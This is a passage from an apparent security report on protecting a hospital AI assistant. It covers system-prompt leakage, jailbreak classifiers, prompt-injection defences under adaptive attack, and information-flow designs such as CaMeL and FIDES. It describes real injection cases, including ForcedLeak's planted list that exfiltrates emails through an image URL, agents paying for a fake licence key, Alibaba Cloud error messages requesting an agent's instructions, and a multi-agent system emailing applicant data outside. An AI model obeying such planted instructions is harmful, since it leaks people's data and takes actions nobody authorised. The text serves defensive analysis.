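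Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model eventually broke. Each one did break when used alone, but when all of them ran together without the output filter, the worst reply scored 0.1, below the 0.3 that a single leaked secret would have scored. Combining these defences therefore helped a lot, at least against 5,000 attacks and as far as the scoring could detect.

Most of the authors work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, and they recommend its product by name in the paper. They have a commercial reason to stress how easily defences fail, but a test at a Brazilian university had similar results. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave models from OpenRouter's catalogue a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk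 each model into revealing it. Of 363 models, 296 revealed the code at least once, 50 did not, and the team could not test the remaining 17. The catalogue includes many small and old models, so the overall share is a poor guide to any one current product. The team also did not test whether a model would protect something it recognises as a patient record more carefully than a meaningless code.

### Why the output filter scored perfectly

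The output filter's record looks decisive. Deep and colleagues attacked it in six long runs, three with the filter alone and three with everything combined, and recorded no leak in 15,000 attacks. (Six runs of 5,000 attacks, as they describe them, would make 30,000.)

But the filter blocked replies containing text from the system prompt, and the scoring then searched the remaining replies for the same text, so it could hardly have found any. If the model had given away a secret in reworded or encoded form, the reply would have passed the filter and the scoring would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both checks miss such replies, and suggest adding a check that judges meaning.

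The scoring also guided the attacker. Every attack on the filter scored zero, so the attacker had no partial successes to build on. If a message had obtained an encoded secret, the attacker would have treated it as a failure. The 15,000 attacks show that the filter reliably did what its code specified, but not how long it would withstand someone who can recognise a disguised secret.

The team also did not test conversations with several messages. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) points out that an attacker can combine evidence from several replies even when each one reveals little.

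### Access tokens and diagnoses

Exact matching works best for secrets like access tokens. A token is a fixed string, known in advance, that almost never appears in an innocent reply, so the filter stops every plain copy and causes almost no false alarms. A user may still extract the token in a disguised form.

A reply can reveal that a neighbour has HIV without naming the disease, by mentioning her medication, her clinic or a blood value. If the assistant has her record in its context and a user asks whether she could donate blood, even the answer "no" can reveal the diagnosis, and no list of forbidden strings will catch that. Blocking every reply that mentions HIV would also stop harmless ones, such as directions to a testing centre. The neighbour may read her own diagnosis, so a filter has to check who is asking as well as what the reply says.

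A block can give information away. Deep and colleagues saw their attacker learn about secrets from changes in the chatbot's refusals. Someone who suspects a particular diagnosis could likewise try to provoke a block and take it as confirmation. This wouldn't help someone guess a long random token, because there are too many possibilities, but a curious neighbour may have only two or three diagnoses to test.

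Exact filters are still useful for medical data in a recognisable format. For example, ordinary software can block any reply that contains a medical record number other than the verified patient's. This also catches some mix-ups between patients.

### Classifiers trained to stop jailbreaks

A classifier that flags text by its meaning could catch some of what exact matching misses. Developers have put much of their classifier work into stopping models from helping people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

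The AI company Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content, which it calls a constitution. It used the list to generate training examples for two classifiers, one that checks questions and one that checks answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this first version increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary conversations. Anthropic then offered rewards for universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most forbidden questions in a field, and says that participants found one.

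*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which reads each question and answer together. Attackers had found that the first version could miss an answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the question. To save computing power, the new system first screens every conversation with a probe of the model's internal activity, then sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier that uses more computing power. The safeguard adds 3.5% as much computing as its predecessor did, and it flagged 0.05% of real traffic in December 2025.

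Testers made about 198,000 attempts to break this system and found one serious weakness, a method that got detailed answers to most of eight questions about weapons. No method got detailed answers to all eight. The count leaves out methods that obtained only a few answers, so it is not a miss rate. The closest figure to a miss rate comes from a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attack conversations, where the best probe alone had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for an earlier design in the same series, using automated tools and a lot of work. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks even for the best-defended systems.

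Protection against jailbreaks varies greatly between developers. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tried 1,500 prepared jailbreaks on leading models in July 2026 and counted one as universal if it worked on more than 75% of requests in a field. They found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 500 jailbreaks that an expert put together, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding a universal jailbreak through random combinations cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The test left out attacks that adapt to their target, so the Claude and GPT results show resistance only to common methods.

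A hospital can also buy or download a ready-made classifier, but these miss far more attacks. Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, tested several on known jailbreaks against three older models. OpenAI's moderation service missed 60–67%, PromptGuard 41–47%, and Llama Guard 4 27–31%. The team's own system, which updates itself from published attacks, missed 6–7%.

False alarms are harder to predict, because they depend on what users write. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied four research detectors on older open models. They set each detector to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, but the worst flagged about 30% of real users' harmless prompts. When they recalibrated on real traffic and allowed only 1% false alarms, no detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average, even though none of the attacks had been adapted to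 it. At BJC HealthCare and WashU, which handle 5 million patient messages a year, a 1% false-alarm rate would mean 50,000 harmless messages flagged annually, and a 0.05% rate would mean 2,500. A hospital should therefore calibrate any classifier on its own patients' messages.

### Why weapons classifiers don't protect patient records

Anthropic's results are impressive, but they don't show that a model can protect business or medical data. A classifier can block instructions for making a nerve agent based on the text alone, because no user should receive them. It can't tell from the text of a blood result whether to release it, because the patient may see it but her neighbour may not. A developer can also generate many training examples about known weapons, while a hospital's confidential facts differ for each patient and change every day.

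The two kinds of attacker also need different things from the model. A weapons builder needs it to reason well, and disguising the answer makes that harder. Cunningham and colleagues found that two such attacks cut a model's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other. Someone looking for a diagnosis only needs the model to repeat a few words from its context. The tests also counted an answer as harmful only if it was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's, whereas a single disclosed word can be a breach for the hospital.

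Existing safeguards are strongest where developers have invested in them. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that researchers at the AI Security Institute needed five hours to jailbreak models for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists offensive hacking, much of advanced biology and some kinds of AI development as areas its classifiers block. The classifiers also block attempts to extract the model's reasoning, which Anthropic wants to keep private, but the list does not include customers' confidential data.

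These classifiers can also interfere with the hospital's work. At its launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions and switched to a less capable model to answer them. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an August update reduced these switches by about 85%, and that questions about lab results and symptoms cause far fewer of them. The checks cover everything the model reads, so a toxicology report in the record might trigger a block unrelated to the patient's question. A hospital that connects its own software to the model also has to set up the switch itself, or a patient whose question is blocked gets no answer.

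### Keep the data out of the context

A hospital should assume that a determined user can obtain anything in the assistant's context, and leave out whatever that user isn't allowed to see. If every search runs with the user's access rights, the software never fetches a neighbour's record, and the assistant can't reveal it even if the user persuades it to ignore every rule.

Passwords and access tokens belong in the program that carries out tool calls. The model requests a record search and the program adds the password, so the model never receives it. The system prompt should contain nothing that would do harm if a patient posted it online. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project, which publishes widely used security guidance, says a system prompt "should not be considered a secret", as Serpa and colleagues note.

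Written rules and classifiers are still useful for behaviour that has little to do with secrecy, such as keeping the assistant from recommending drugs. They also slow attacks down. In Deep and colleagues' long runs, the first defended chatbot to break did so after nearly 400 messages. A hospital knows which patient each account belongs to, so it can limit the number of messages and investigate an account that keeps setting off the filters. These limits wouldn't make it safe to leave secrets in the context, because GPT-5.4 with no added defence broke within 100 messages.

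Leaving data out of a model's context makes its answers worse when they should take account of something the user may not know. Suppose a patient's record contains a warning that her partner is violent and may be reading her messages. The assistant ought to take particular care with her, but if the warning is in its context, the partner may be able to extract it. Ordinary software can check for the warning instead and send her messages straight to a nurse. The hospital should also send some other patients' messages to a nurse, because if only patients with such a warning had to wait for one, the wait would reveal the warning.

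## How well do training and filters stop instructions hidden in documents?

Limiting an assistant's searches to data the user may access does not stop prompt injection, because the assistant can follow a planted instruction while working for someone entitled to that data, as in EchoLeak. For example, a patient might forward a letter from a private clinic that contains an instruction to send her full record to an outside address. If a nurse with access to the record asks for a summary and the model follows that instruction, it sends the record outside the hospital.

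Because the assistant has to read such letters, developers have tried to train models to read a document without following the instructions in it, and to build filters that catch planted text before it reaches the model.

### How the defences work

The easiest defences to add change only the prompt. Spotlighting adds special markers that show the model which text to trust. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the document so that the model keeps following it. Both rely on the model acting on the added text. Tags hardly affected Ye and colleagues' probes in the gardening conversation, which suggests one reason why it may not.

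Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, with text retrieved through a tool, such as a letter, ranked last. This ranking is hard to apply because a good assistant should act on some of the requests in a letter. If a cardiologist wants a blood test repeated in two weeks, the draft reply should mention it. The model has to identify which of the letter's requests belong to the nurse's task.

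A third approach is to train the model on attacks. The developer produces many documents with planted instructions and rewards the model for carrying on with the user's task. StruQ and Meta SecAlign are published examples. OpenAI trains its models against attacks from an automated attacker called GPT-Red.

Detectors are classifiers that scan incoming content. Two research systems instead test how a model responds to that content. Data Sentinel shows a model the document and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. If the model fails, it has probably followed instructions in the document instead. MELON runs an agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the document must have prompted them, because the summary request did not call for them.

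Detectors easily raise false alarms. When Google searched the public web for typical injection phrases, most of the matches were in research papers, teaching material and articles about security, so Google had to sort them with its Gemini model and then by hand. Hospital letters rarely discuss prompt injection, but they contain many instructions to stop one drug, start another or forward a result to a colleague. A detector that flagged every instruction would flag most discharge letters, but one that flagged only suspicious wording would miss an attack written like ordinary correspondence, as Microsoft's classifier did in EchoLeak.

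### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Until late 2025, researchers usually tested such defences against fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for the majority. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

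The automated attacks ran in a loop like Deep and colleagues', using each attempt's score to improve the next. Nasr's team set no tight limit on computing power because it wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence at all. It tested most of the prompt-injection defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office work with tools such as email and calendars. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted task.

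Ten of the twelve defences were meant to stop prompt injection:

| Defence | Approach | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeated request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | All cases tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% for each |
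| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Trap | All cases tested |
| MELON | Trap | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

AgentDojo's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign. The other two defences, designed to stop jailbreaks, failed in at least 96% of cases.

People broke the defences even more often than the programs did. In a contest with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 participants attacked 40 challenges that combined different defences, models and tasks, and together they beat all 40. On a subset that the automated search also attempted, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants as a group succeeded 100% of the time.

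These percentages describe the outcome of a long search, not the chance that a single planted letter will work. One version of the attack made 160 tries at each task. The program that attacked the detectors also had access to their confidence scores, and contestants could watch the agent's tool calls as it worked. Someone who writes to a hospital sees neither, but he may be able to rent the same model and buy the same detector, practise on them and send only the text that worked.

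Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the defences by these figures because they used different benchmarks for different defences, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it a safe choice. They still think detectors are worth having, since detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks. But a supplier that reports almost no successful attacks from a fixed list has shown very little about how well its product would withstand a determined attacker.

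### What newer models withstand

The study also explains why training on attacks had worked so badly. Developers of image-recognition systems had found that a system trained on a fixed set of attacks soon fails against new ones. Training made systems meaningfully more robust only when it included a search for new attacks on the system as it learned. Because GPT-Red is an automated attacker, it seems closer to that method than StruQ or Meta SecAlign were.

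OpenAI's models have become much better at resisting instructions hidden in documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results equivalent to a 0.21% success rate for attacks planted in outside content, down from 3.77% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks in which the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions succeeded only 0.01% of the time against Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a rate of about 0.05% for such attacks on Sol. Both models are much better at resisting a user than at resisting a document. The test attacks came from GPT-Red, which OpenAI also trains against, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

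Anthropic's models have improved too. VentureBeat reports that attacks on a browser agent succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against the later Opus 4.8, both without added safeguards. Adding safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%. An organisation that connects its own software to such a model needs to check which of these safeguards come with it.

Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, got the most impressive result in July 2026, in a test that Anthropic commissioned. It compared Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with OpenAI's, Codex. The 72 scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, involved harms such as data theft and financial fraud, and Trajectory Labs ran each of them ten times. In Claude Code's auto mode an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action, and Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review. Anthropic's *Auto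 mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these results:

| Model and setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models without added safeguards | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none of the models in the table faced attacks adapted to it. The test was therefore closer to a fixed list of attacks than to the loop that Nasr and colleagues used. Attacks developed on one Claude model might work better on its successors than on a competitor's model, which would make Claude's lead more impressive. But Anthropic could also have fixed Opus 4.7's weaknesses in the later models without seeing these attacks.

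The test used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection and left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. This matters for the comparison because GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on browser tasks. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* covers newer models and reports higher attack success rates. PromptArmor, a security vendor, advertises the benchmark as having the highest such rates against leading models, so it has a reason to choose attacks that work. It planted the attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. They succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The highest rate was 91.4%, against Grok 4.5.

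The margins of error for Astra and Fable 5.2 are both about four percentage points, so the difference between those two could be chance. The gap between them and Grok is too large to be chance, and a hospital can greatly reduce its risk just by choosing a more resistant model. The absolute rates are less useful because they depend heavily on the attacks and the task. Opus 5 also scored 10.0% in PromptArmor's test, though Anthropic's latest models had let through almost no attacks in Trajectory Labs' test, even without safeguards. Neither company tested a hospital assistant.

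### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

When 720 attacks all fail, the true success rate may still be above zero. The usual upper bound is about 0.4%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of no successes in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation.

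However, Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. Runs of the same scenario will often end the same way, so the attempts were not independent. If they always did, only the 72 scenarios would count, and the upper bound would be about 4%, ten times the bound for 720 independent attempts. The proper figure lies between the two bounds, depending on how much the outcome varies from run to run.

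The same uncertainty affects the 5.83% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which corresponds to 42 successes. These could come from 42 scenarios in which the attack worked once each, or from as few as five in which it worked nearly every time. The second pattern would be worse for a hospital, because an attacker who found one of the five could use it repeatedly. Buyers should therefore ask a supplier how many different scenarios it tested and in how many at least one attempt succeeded.

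Neither bound covers attacks unlike those in the test. The 720 failures are little evidence of how the hospital's product would fare against a new method, or against an old one adapted to that product.

### Attacks in real use

A small success rate matters more when people attempt attacks more often. For a long time, nearly all known attacks were researchers' demonstrations. The first good evidence of wider use came in 2026.

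Google's scan, published in April, used an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Many of the planted instructions it found were pranks or attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business. A small number were crude attempts to steal data or delete files. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The scan didn't cover email or most social media, so it doesn't show what might arrive in a hospital's inbox.

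Criminals have started to use hidden instructions for fraud. In March, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, about injections in real use. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes one case from Unit 42's work, a scam page with hidden text meant to get it past an AI ad reviewer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. In one, a fake documentation page told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested the page on an agent running 26 different models, and four of them paid.

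Proofpoint also found tools for sale on criminal forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. An invitation can appear in a victim's calendar before they accept it, and an assistant that summarises the day's appointments will read it. Proofpoint, which sells email security, believes that most attackers still target people because that continues to work well. A hospital probably receives few such messages today, but little prevents the number from growing.

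Planted instructions can also come from a company that the organisation does business with. In early December, a developer using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool through an AI agent began to receive error messages addressed to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the messages contained requests for the computer's login name and internet address, the location of the project's code and the agent's own instructions. Alibaba Cloud said it had meant to detect automated abuse and would stop returning such information in the form of prompts. There is no evidence that any agent complied, and one other user tried to reproduce the messages but could not.

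The developer's checks suggested that the messages came from Alibaba's own servers, over a connection with a valid certificate. A rule limiting the assistant to content from approved suppliers would therefore have let them through. In a hospital, the equivalent would be an instruction in a file from its regular laboratory, placed there by the laboratory or by someone who had broken into its systems.

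### How a small rate grows

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to some of the rates above.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (latest Claude models, Trajectory Labs) | 0.9% | 9% | 59% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's test) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
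| 0.5% (Opus 4.8 with safeguards, browser) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol in Auto-review) | 45% | 99.8% | Nearly 100% |

BJC HealthCare and WashU receive 5 million patient messages a year. Nobody has measured how common planted instructions are in hospital messages, but if one in 10,000 carried one, a figure invented for illustration, there would be 500 attempts a year. A model that obeys 0.09% of planted instructions would have a 36% chance of obeying at least one of the 500. At 0.5%, the chance would be 92%.

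Real attempts are not fully independent. According to VentureBeat, in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an attack in a graphical interface without safeguards worked 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. The formula predicts almost certain success after 200 attempts, but the measured figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards, presumably because some set-ups resist however often the attacker tries. In a coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. Repeating one attack many times is less effective than the formula predicts, but an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than it predicts, as the adaptive attacks on the twelve defences did.

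The companies that build these models don't expect to stop every attack. OpenAI has written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved (quoted in Fortune, 2025), and Gavish (2026) takes the same view in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. A hospital should still choose a resistant model and turn on the detectors, because cutting the success rate from 5.83% to 0.09% prevents more than 98% of successful attacks if the number of attempts stays the same. It should also assume that a letter with hidden instructions will eventually get through, and work out which records the assistant could reach at that moment and where it could send them.

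## What can limits enforced in code guarantee?

A hospital can be sure which records a hijacked assistant could reach only if something other than the model sets the limit. The program that carries out the model's tool calls can set it, because a letter that manipulates the model has no influence on that program. If the program has no function for deleting records, nobody can get the assistant to delete one.

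### Narrow tools

Developers often connect general-purpose tools because they are quick to set up. With a general email tool, the model fills in the recipient, text and attachments, so a planted instruction can change all of them. A narrower tool for the hospital assistant would accept only the text of a reply, and software would address it to the patient whose message the assistant is answering. A record tool could let the model name only a field, such as current medication, while software fills in the verified patient's number.

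Least privilege must also hold when one agent delegates part of its work to another. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) proposes that a sub-task may use a resource only if the original task, the tool and the organisation all allow it. Permissions can then shrink along the chain of delegation but never grow, which can be proved from set intersection. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose platform applies such rules, and the paper's claim to have detected every attack in its tests deserves more caution than the proof. The proof also doesn't show whether a hospital, for example, chose sensible permissions for the original task.

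Other limits reduce the damage that an attacker can do with the tools that remain:

| Limit | In the hospital assistant | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | The program obtains a key that opens one patient's record and expires after ten minutes | Misuse of that record within the ten minutes |
| Isolated environment | Software opens attachments on a temporary virtual machine with no network connection and no hospital files | False statements in the attachment, which the model reads afterwards |
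| Volume cap | The assistant can open one record and send one reply per incoming message | Theft of that one record |
| Spending cap | The program stops calling the model once it has used up a daily budget | An attacker who uses up the budget so that patients get no answers |

A cap on record access has to apply at the right level. If a hospital that receives 14,000 patient messages a day capped its assistant at 20,000 records a day, an attacker could take 6,000 records without exceeding the cap. With a cap of one record per message, the attacker would need a separate successful attack for each record.

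### Approved destinations and the Agentforce flaw

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three conditions for data theft to remove. Organisations usually do this with an allowlist, a list of destinations to which software may send data. A flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer data, shows how such a list can fail.

Sasi Levi of the security company Noma disclosed the flaw in September 2025 in *ForcedLeak: AI Agent risks exposed in Salesforce AgentForce*. Willison's post about the disclosure, *ForcedLeak*, reproduces the planted text. The attacker entered it in a web form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers, or "leads". When an employee later asked the assistant about that lead, the model read the text, which was a numbered list. The list included a question about what colour red and yellow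 make, a request for the leads' email addresses and, as its last item, an instruction to end the answer with an image whose web address contained those email addresses.

As in EchoLeak, a content security policy allowed the page to load images only from approved domains, but the registration of one of those domains had expired. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the domain was on sale for $5 and that test data reached the researchers' server. Noma, quoted by Salesforce Ben, called the expired domain "a trusted exfiltration channel". Noma reported the problem on 28 July and Salesforce deployed a fix on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce took back the domain and began to check links in its agents' output against a list of trusted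 addresses, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce patches critical ForcedLeak* (2025).

The software had enforced its rule correctly. Salesforce trusted the domain's owner, but the list contained only the domain's name, which someone else could later acquire. In EchoLeak, the approved domain still had the right owner but forwarded requests to other addresses. A hospital could make a similar mistake by approving a file-sharing site where anyone, including the attacker, can open an account. Each listed domain therefore needs someone responsible for checking who owns it and what it does.

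The hospital assistant may not need such a list, because it can send its replies through the patient portal and show staff plain text that loads nothing from the web. These measures don't cover the case where somebody else has taken over a patient's account.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

An allowlist is less useful when the assistant has good reasons to write to many addresses, such as those of family doctors and pharmacies. Then the software also needs to track where each address came from. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) describe CaMeL, a system they built that does this.

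CaMeL builds on a two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and can request tool calls, but never sees text from outsiders. Another model reads that text but has no tools. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain, this separation alone leaves a gap, because an attacker who can't change which tool the agent uses may still change the data that goes into it. CaMeL closes the gap by tracking the data:

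1. The planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out which tools to call and what to do with the results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores each tool's result in a variable, and the planning model doesn't see the contents.
3. Where the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter gives the text to the reading model and asks for a particular kind of value, such as a date or an email address.
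4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value that the program derives from several others inherits the restrictions of all of them.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a small function that examines the inputs and their labels and then allows or blocks the call.

### A planted address

Suppose a nurse has a patient's file open and tells an agent, "Send this patient's appointment letter to the address on file." Earlier that morning, someone guessed the patient's password and sent a message from the patient's account, claiming that the address on file was out of date and giving a new email address for all letters. An ordinary agent that reads the message while looking for the letter might well use the new address.

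CaMeL's planning model receives only the nurse's sentence. A sensible program fetches the letter and the email address in the contact record, then sends the letter to that address. It never opens the message, so the planted address does not affect where the letter goes.

The planning model might also write a clumsier program that gathers everything in the file and uses the reading model to extract the patient's address. The reading model could wrongly return the planted one. But the hospital's policy for the email tool requires recipient addresses to come from the contact record or a member of staff, and the label on this address lists the patient's message as a source, so the interpreter blocks the call. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a program extracts a colleague's address from chat messages and the check rejects it. A hospital could also have the software show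 the nurse where the address came from and let her decide.

Now suppose the hospital lets patients edit their contact details online, and the intruder changed the patient's address that way instead of sending a message. The new address is correctly labelled as coming from the contact record, so the policy allows the call and the letter goes to the intruder. To prevent this, the hospital would have to label the address with who last changed it. It could then treat a new address as untrusted until the patient confirms it by another route, such as by phoning her on her old number.

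### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, the agent's actions stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Second, the software enforces a security policy on every tool call. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it can't add a branch or cause a tool to receive data whose label the policy forbids.

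The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The user's request is trustworthy. If the nurse pastes a suspicious email into her request, the planning model reads it as her own words.
- The labels are correct when data enters the system.
- Every action goes through the interpreter, and the interpreter tracks labels without gaps.
- The policies cover the harms the hospital cares about.

Even if all of these hold, an attacker can corrupt a value or a summary. For example, text in a message could make the reading model describe chest pain as a question about parking. If the nurse relies on that summary, the patient may wait for days. CaMeL would not block this attack, because no data has leaked and no forbidden tool has run. It also would not block a false lab value in a forwarded letter that changes a clinician's judgement about a dose.

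Some requests also ask the agent to follow instructions in a document. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched off on a task that required it to read a file and follow the instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so an attacker who controlled the file could choose which tools to call. The actions stayed within the plan, but the plan allowed almost anything. A nurse who tells the assistant to "do whatever the cardiologist's letter asks" creates the same problem, and only the policies on individual tools can then block a harmful action.

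Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. Suppose a program changes a variable only for patients without HIV. For a patient with HIV, the variable keeps its old value, which reveals the diagnosis, but CaMeL may still label it public because it updates labels only on the branch that runs. The loop that retries failed programs can also leak secrets. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal it piece by piece. Outsiders should find both gaps hard to exploit because they can't write the program, but the examples show that label tracking is easy to get wrong.

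### Microsoft's FIDES

CaMeL is an example of information-flow control, in which data is labelled by origin and sensitivity, and software enforces where data with each label may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses the same idea with a more flexible planner.

In FIDES, an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who is allowed to read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people allowed to read both may read it. Suppose the patient and a ward nurse are allowed to read a blood result, while the same nurse and a social worker are allowed to read a safeguarding note. A text drawn from both may then go only to the nurse.

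Software can enforce two basic policies with these labels. The first allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision. The second allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read it. Costa and colleagues point out that the second policy doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself, though it limits the effect. With only this policy, a hijacked hospital assistant could not send a patient's record to a stranger, but it could still cancel the patient's appointment.

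Under the rule about untrusted influence, once an ordinary agent has read a single email, everything it does next counts as untrusted, and the software blocks most of its useful tools. FIDES therefore puts untrusted text into variables, as CaMeL does, but its planner can choose one step at a time instead of writing the whole program in advance. The planner may open a variable when it needs to, but it then loses access to some tools. It can also have an isolated model answer a narrow question about the text, such as whether an email requests a meeting. A policy can accept a yes or no from an untrusted source because a single word can't contain a planted instruction.

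This helps when an assistant answers patients without a nurse's request and the only new text is the patient's message. The isolated model could classify each message as rescheduling, repeat prescription, clinical question or other. Software would then run the plan the hospital had written for that category. A planted instruction could put a message in the wrong category but couldn't create a new category. The hospital would still have to make sure that a misclassified message does no harm, for instance by having a nurse read every message that mentions a symptom.

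Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the office-work benchmark that Nasr and colleagues also used. An ordinary agent without policies fell for 152 attacks. With policies on, no attack that they judged to be real succeeded, even against the ordinary agent. The policies reduced the number of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no policies | Ordinary agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
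|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

GPT-4o often made mistakes with the variables. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, a stronger model at the time.

The perfect security score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted exactly those fields that the benchmark's attacks use. A hospital doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, so it must decide for itself whether to trust, say, the comment field in a file from its laboratory. By design, FIDES also does not cover leaks through the agent's choice of actions. If the assistant books a clinic visit only for patients on HIV medication, someone who sees the booking learns the diagnosis.

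### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee can fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by its own copy of CaMeL. They planted an instruction in a database of job applicants to email the data to an outside address, then asked the system to send a summary of the applicants to a colleague on Slack. A coordinating agent fetched the data through a database agent, had it summarised and passed the summary, which still contained the planted instruction, to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planning model treats all input from the coordinating agent as trusted requests, so it added the email to its plan and the agent sent the data to the outside address.

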